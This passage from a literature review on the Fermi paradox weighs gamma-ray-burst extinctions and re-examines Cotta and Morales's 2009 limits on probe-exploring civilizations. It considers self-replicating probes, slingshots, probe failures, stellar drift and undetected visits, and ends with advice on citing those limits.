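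Most of the later evidence is against gamma-ray bursts having reset the galaxy so recently. In *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (2014), Piran and Jimenez put the chance that a burst caused a mass extinction on Earth in the last 500 million years at 50 percent, with a higher risk nearer the galactic centre. In *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* (2020), Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues estimated about 1.3 life-threatening events at the Sun's distance over the same period. They found the region between 2 and 8 kiloparsecs from the centre safest, because most long bursts come from stars poor in heavy elements, which are now scarce there. At their rate, about three-quarters of the planets at the Sun's distance would have escaped any such event in the last 100 million years.

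Some estimates are even lower. In *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* (2008), Prantzos thought, for the same reason, that the Milky Way had probably had almost no bursts for several billion years. The review *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018) cites a calculation by Gowanlock in which bursts sterilized very few of the galaxy's stars in the last billion years, most of them in its thinly populated outskirts.

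The best recent evidence on the other side is a gamma-ray burst in October 2022, by far the brightest on record. Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, argue that it may belong to a separate population with unusually narrow jets. Such a burst could cause a mass extinction from 32 kiloparsecs away, about the width of the galaxy, and every planet in the Milky Way would undergo such an extinction about every 500 million years. They expect that confirming this population would take more than a century of observation. Even if it exists, its bursts could not reset the whole galaxy at once. A pair of jets 0.8 degrees in half-width covers about one ten-thousandth of the sky, so each burst would hit only a narrow part of the galaxy, and different planets would be hit at different times.

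A mass extinction may also be too mild for Annis's argument. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (Barnes, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extinctions like the one 445 million years ago, which killed 85 percent of marine species, from events that kill everything on a planet. Life on Earth regained its diversity within about 10 million years of that extinction. The book estimates that a star in a galaxy like ours is exposed to a burst that would kill everything on a planet once per million billion years. Recovering diversity does not mean re-evolving intelligence, and Ćirković and Vukotić expected any major disruption to delay intelligence greatly. But they also acknowledged that the lethal range of bursts was in dispute, and treated bursts as a stand-in for any catastrophe that acts across the galaxy.

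Vukotić and Ćirković later wrote with Vladimir Đošović, in *Advanced aspects of Galactic habitability* (2019), that recent work had, if anything, overemphasized catastrophes. They simulated competition between catastrophes and colonization at 1,000 sites over 10 billion years, trying 14,641 combinations of the two rates. Most combinations still left few civilizations at the end. Catastrophes stopped dominating when both they and new colonies came more than about 100 million years apart, and Spinelli and colleagues and Finke and Razzaque estimated that life-threatening bursts are much further apart than that.

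## How other assumptions change the result, and what it can be cited for

The limit of 315 launches per million years applies to fleets that never grow, fly at a tenth of light speed for 50 million years without failing, and leave a trace when they visit Earth. Of these assumptions, the fixed size of the fleets affects the limit most.

### Probes that copy themselves

Wiley objects to models without self-replicating probes partly because the home system must supply all the material and energy for a fixed fleet, but only enough for the first few probes of a self-replicating one. Tipler had already made the same point about expense, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026).

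Wiley also wrote that Bjørk, like Cotta and Morales, excluded self-replicating probes mainly because of two earlier papers: a 1983 paper by Sagan and Newman on runaway copying, and a 2005 review by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand on probes that prey on each other. This is wrong about the 2009 paper, which does not cite Chyba and Hand and cites Sagan and Newman only for the point that Tipler's estimate of 300 million years is too optimistic, given how much mass his probes would consume. Bjørk cites Chyba and Hand but not Sagan and Newman, and he accepted that perfect self-replicating probes would be much faster than his own.

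When Cotta and Morales judged a 256-host fleet no slower than Tipler's probes and less risky, they were comparing unequal speeds. Their fleet flies 300 times faster than the probes behind his figure of 300 million years. A formula from Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, makes a fairer comparison possible:

front speed = v / (1 + v · s / h)

Here v is the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed, s is the years a probe spends building copies at each stop, and h is the distance between stops in light-years. Barlow used v = 0.01, s = 1,000 and h = 100, so the front moves at 0.0091 of light speed and crosses 100,000 light-years in 11 million years. If the probes fly at a tenth of light speed, the front crosses in 2 million years, compared with 40 to 60 million for the fixed fleet.

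The case for the fixed fleet therefore depends on how dangerous copying is. Sagan and Newman feared that a copying error could let probes multiply without limit until they had turned the galaxy's matter into more probes. They expected that prudent civilizations would never build such machines. Tipler had already suggested in 1980 that engineers could design the probes so that faulty copies would not work. Wiley compared the risk to that of cancer. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one per star, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer.

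Nicholson and Forgan objected that a probe is not like a single cell, since it would have many cell-like components as well as complex software. They still doubted that fear of mutation would stop every civilization. Forgan (2019) points out in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that a ban would have to restrain every small group able to build one probe. Hart made the same kind of objection to sociological explanations.

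Chyba and Hand worried that some mutant probes would start to consume the others as a convenient source of parts. Wiley replied that predators could not catch probes spreading in all directions at full speed. A predator that arose on one side of the home star could leave the region beyond it unexplored, but it could not stop the probes heading the other way. Enough predators on all sides might confine one civilization's probes, but another civilization's could still explore the regions those probes did not reach.

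Forgan simulated predator and prey probes on a network of 500 stars. In the basic setup, each star could support 20,000 ordinary probes, but with predators the equations for a single star settle at about 1,000. That is a 95 percent reduction, but one probe near the Sun would be enough for the paradox to remain. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) corrects some of Forgan's assumptions and also concludes that predators cannot resolve the paradox.

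If a self-replicating fleet reaches every star, it is certain to reach Earth, so the rule of three expected visits becomes a rule of three expected launches. About three expected launches over the whole evidence window give a 95 percent chance of a visit, provided the probes have had time to arrive. The other 5 percent is the chance that nobody launched at all. For a window of 100 million years, fixed fleets would need about 440 launches to give the same chance. For a window of 3 billion years, three self-replicating launches amount to one per billion years.

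A few self-replicating fleets would lower the published limit. If one launch in 100 were self-replicating and the rest followed scenario S1, the limit for a one-million-year window would fall from 315 to about 155, because that one fleet would be about as likely to reach Earth as the other 99 combined.

Wiley estimates that between 100 and 100 billion self-replicating probes should be in the Solar System now. Wiley gets the low figure by assuming that 100,000 societies have existed, counting colonies separately, that a tenth of them sent probes, and that each mission reached 1 percent of the galaxy. Wiley also reports published estimates of as few as 300 civilizations. With 300 societies, the same fractions give 0.3 probes, so the estimate does little to show that probes should be here unless civilizations are common.

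### Slingshots and larger fleets

A slow probe can gain speed by swinging past stars. It leaves each star as fast as it arrived, relative to that star, but in a new direction. Because the star is moving, the probe can end up faster relative to the galaxy.

Forgan and colleagues simulated a single probe, which did not copy itself, touring a million stars. It started at about 9 kilometres a second, comparable to the speed of the Voyager spacecraft. The tour took 45 billion years under the probe's own power and 0.4 billion years with slingshots along the same route. When the probe chose each next star for the biggest boost, the tour took 20 billion years because the probe kept making long detours.

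Slingshots would add almost no speed to the 2009 fleets, because a star's gravity barely bends the path of a fast probe. Forgan and colleagues found that the gain becomes negligible for probes faster than about 1 percent of light speed. At 10 percent of light speed, their formula gives a change in velocity of at most 13 kilometres a second for a probe skimming the surface of a Sun-like star. That is 0.04 percent of the probe's speed, and it is mostly a change of direction.

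They also estimated that a fixed fleet of 100 billion Voyager-like probes could explore the galaxy in about a billion years. Building that many at the rate the world builds cars, about 50 million a year, would take 2,000 years. The main runs in the 2009 paper use at most 64 hosts and 4,096 subprobes.

Raising that cap to include fleets with 128 and 256 hosts in scenario S1 would roughly halve the limit, to about 150 launches per million years. These fleets would make up only 2.4 percent of launches, but they would roughly double the average coverage if they explored at the rates Cotta and Morales found in their additional experiments.

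Nicholson and Forgan repeated the slingshot study with probes that copy themselves at every star. Exploring 200,000 stars took 5 to 10 million years with powered flight and about 1 million with slingshots. They extrapolated these results to roughly 100 million and 10 million years for the whole galaxy. Copying took no extra time in their model because each probe gathered the material in flight. Information about which stars had been claimed also reached every probe instantly.

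The figure of 100 million years cannot be right for the speed they used. At 9 kilometres a second, a probe travels 3,000 light-years in that time and would need more than 3 billion years to cross 100,000 light-years. The slingshot figure is possible, but only if the probe averages about 1% of light speed for the full crossing, and slingshots stop helping at about that speed. Barlow's estimate is a better source for a crossing time of about 10 million years, because a reader can check it from three stated inputs.

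### Failures and moving stars

A subprobe travelling at a tenth of light speed covers about five million light-years in 50 million years, twice the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. A subprobe in the 64-host fleet passes about 530,000 stars in that time. Bjørk thought it very unlikely that a probe would last even the 100,000 years or so needed for one sector, but Cotta and Morales considered 50 million years achievable for a civilization that can use the whole energy output of its star.

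If hosts failed at random after an average of 5 million years, a fleet would explore about a tenth as much, and the limit would rise from 315 to about 3,000 launches per million years. Nicholson and Forgan cite simulations by Daniel Cartin in which component failures hindered fixed fleets even in the Sun's neighbourhood, and sending more probes did not completely solve the problem.

A probe that lasts for millions of years must be able to repair itself. Nicholson and Forgan suggest that a civilization able to build such a probe could probably go on to build one that copies itself, and Bjørk thought the two equally difficult to build. The long probe lifetime in the 2009 model therefore makes technical difficulty a weaker reason for excluding self-replication, which leaves caution as the main reason.

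The stars also move during the search. Cotta and Morales corrected for the rotation of the galaxy, but not for the motion of neighbouring stars relative to one another. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, uses a speed of 30 kilometres a second for this motion, or about 31 parsecs per million years. A sector near the Sun is 42 parsecs wide, so many of its stars would drift into other sectors within a couple of million years. A fleet would then visit some stars twice and miss others that had moved into sectors it had already searched.

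This probably matters little for small fleets, which explore so few stars that they would rarely reach the same star twice. It matters more for the 64-host fleet, which covers 18 percent of the habitable zone.

The motion of stars helps slow settlers spread. In the model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the settlement front crosses the galaxy in less than 300 million years, even with slow ships. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) calculates that settlers who wait for another star to pass close by could spread through the galaxy within 2 billion years, without ever travelling more than a few light-years at a time. A probe at a tenth of light speed moves a thousand times faster than the stars drift, so it gains almost nothing by waiting for a star to approach.

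### Whether Earth has gone unvisited

The 2009 limits assume that no probe has visited Earth within the evidence window. But a subprobe flying straight at a tenth of light speed would cross from one side of Neptune's orbit to the other in three and a half days, and only a lasting trace would reveal its visit.

Forgan and colleagues pointed out that leaving a beacon at every star would be an industrial task comparable to building a large fleet. Cotta and Morales suggested that probes might mark only systems with complex life, which would require far fewer beacons. But then the long evidence windows apply only to civilizations that choose to leave beacons or whose probes sterilize planets.

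The engineer Robert Freitas argued in 1983 that people had been too confident that no probe was here. Nicholson and Forgan summarize his argument as saying that nobody will find an object its makers meant to hide, and that a camouflaged probe might be waiting for a species advanced enough to detect it. This argument is difficult to test, but a probe could also go unnoticed because it is small. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that people have explored so little of the Solar System that it is unsurprising nobody has found probes 1 to 10 metres across.

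Old evidence may also have disappeared. In *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (Nautilus, 2020), the astronomer Jason Wright argues that unmaintained technology on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System will eventually be destroyed or buried. He thinks we can look back only millions of years, and not very well. A window of 100 million years is therefore hard to defend for anything less obvious than sterilization or an exceptionally durable beacon.

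We can adjust the limit for missed visits. If we would have noticed only one visit in ten, about 30 would have to occur before it was surprising that we had found none, and the limit would rise from 315 to about 3,150.

Searches so far do not provide a good figure for that fraction. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), astronomers had made only a handful of searches for artefacts in the Solar System, including at stable points in the Earth–Moon system and on the lunar surface. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) still describes such searches as the least explored part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because they often require expensive space missions. It proposes looking for sunlight glinting off artificial surfaces instead. *Technosignature Searches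 of Interstellar Objects* (2025) argues that current sky surveys, including that of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, could set strong limits on technology among objects that enter the Solar System from other stars.

### Citing the 2009 limits

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) discuss the Great Filter without citing Cotta and Morales's paper. The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's 1998 hypothesis that some step between lifeless matter and colonization of the galaxy is extremely improbable. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish an early filter, which makes intelligent life rare, from a late one, which destroys civilizations before they spread through space. They give 50 million to one billion years as the time needed to colonize the galaxy, citing Newman and Sagan. Their own calculation concerns self-replicating probes that travel between galaxies.

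Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) does not cite the paper either. Ivliev places the filter before a civilization can run self-extending industry in space, and estimates that probes at 1% of light speed could then cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. In 2026, the astronomer David Kipping also extended Hart's and Tipler's reasoning to self-replicating probes from other galaxies, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).

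Models of expanding civilizations can also work without simulating a fleet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Moore 2022) reviews a model by Hanson and three colleagues that has three variables: the speed of expansion, the number of improbable steps to a technological civilization, and the chance that such a civilization starts to expand.

Wiley cites the 2009 paper as an example of a model that leaves out self-replication. Forgan and colleagues cite it for an upper limit of about 1,000 exploring civilizations, but don't state the probe lifetime or evidence window. Nicholson and Forgan state both conditions and use the paper to argue that fixed fleets explore slowly.

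The limits could still be used in an argument about the Great Filter if the writer states which kind of probe each limit applies to. For fixed fleets and evidence that lasts 3 billion years, the absence of visits becomes unlikely once more than about one habitable star in 42 million has launched a fleet. For self-replicating fleets that reach every star, the threshold is one in 3.9 billion, which would require a filter nearly 100 times as strong. We can't tell from either number where the filter lies, because launches would be equally rare if life seldom began, if civilizations died out early, or if they chose not to send probes.

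The paper is a sound source for the claim that small fixed fleets explore the galaxy slowly. It also supports the claim that many independent launches would still make a visit to Earth likely. A citation for the second claim should give the limit in launches per million years, along with the probe lifetime and the evidence window.

Cotta and Morales did not simulate self-replicating probes, so their paper is not a source for how fast such probes could cross the galaxy. Barlow is a better reference for that, and *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* is a better one for settlers who travel between moving stars.
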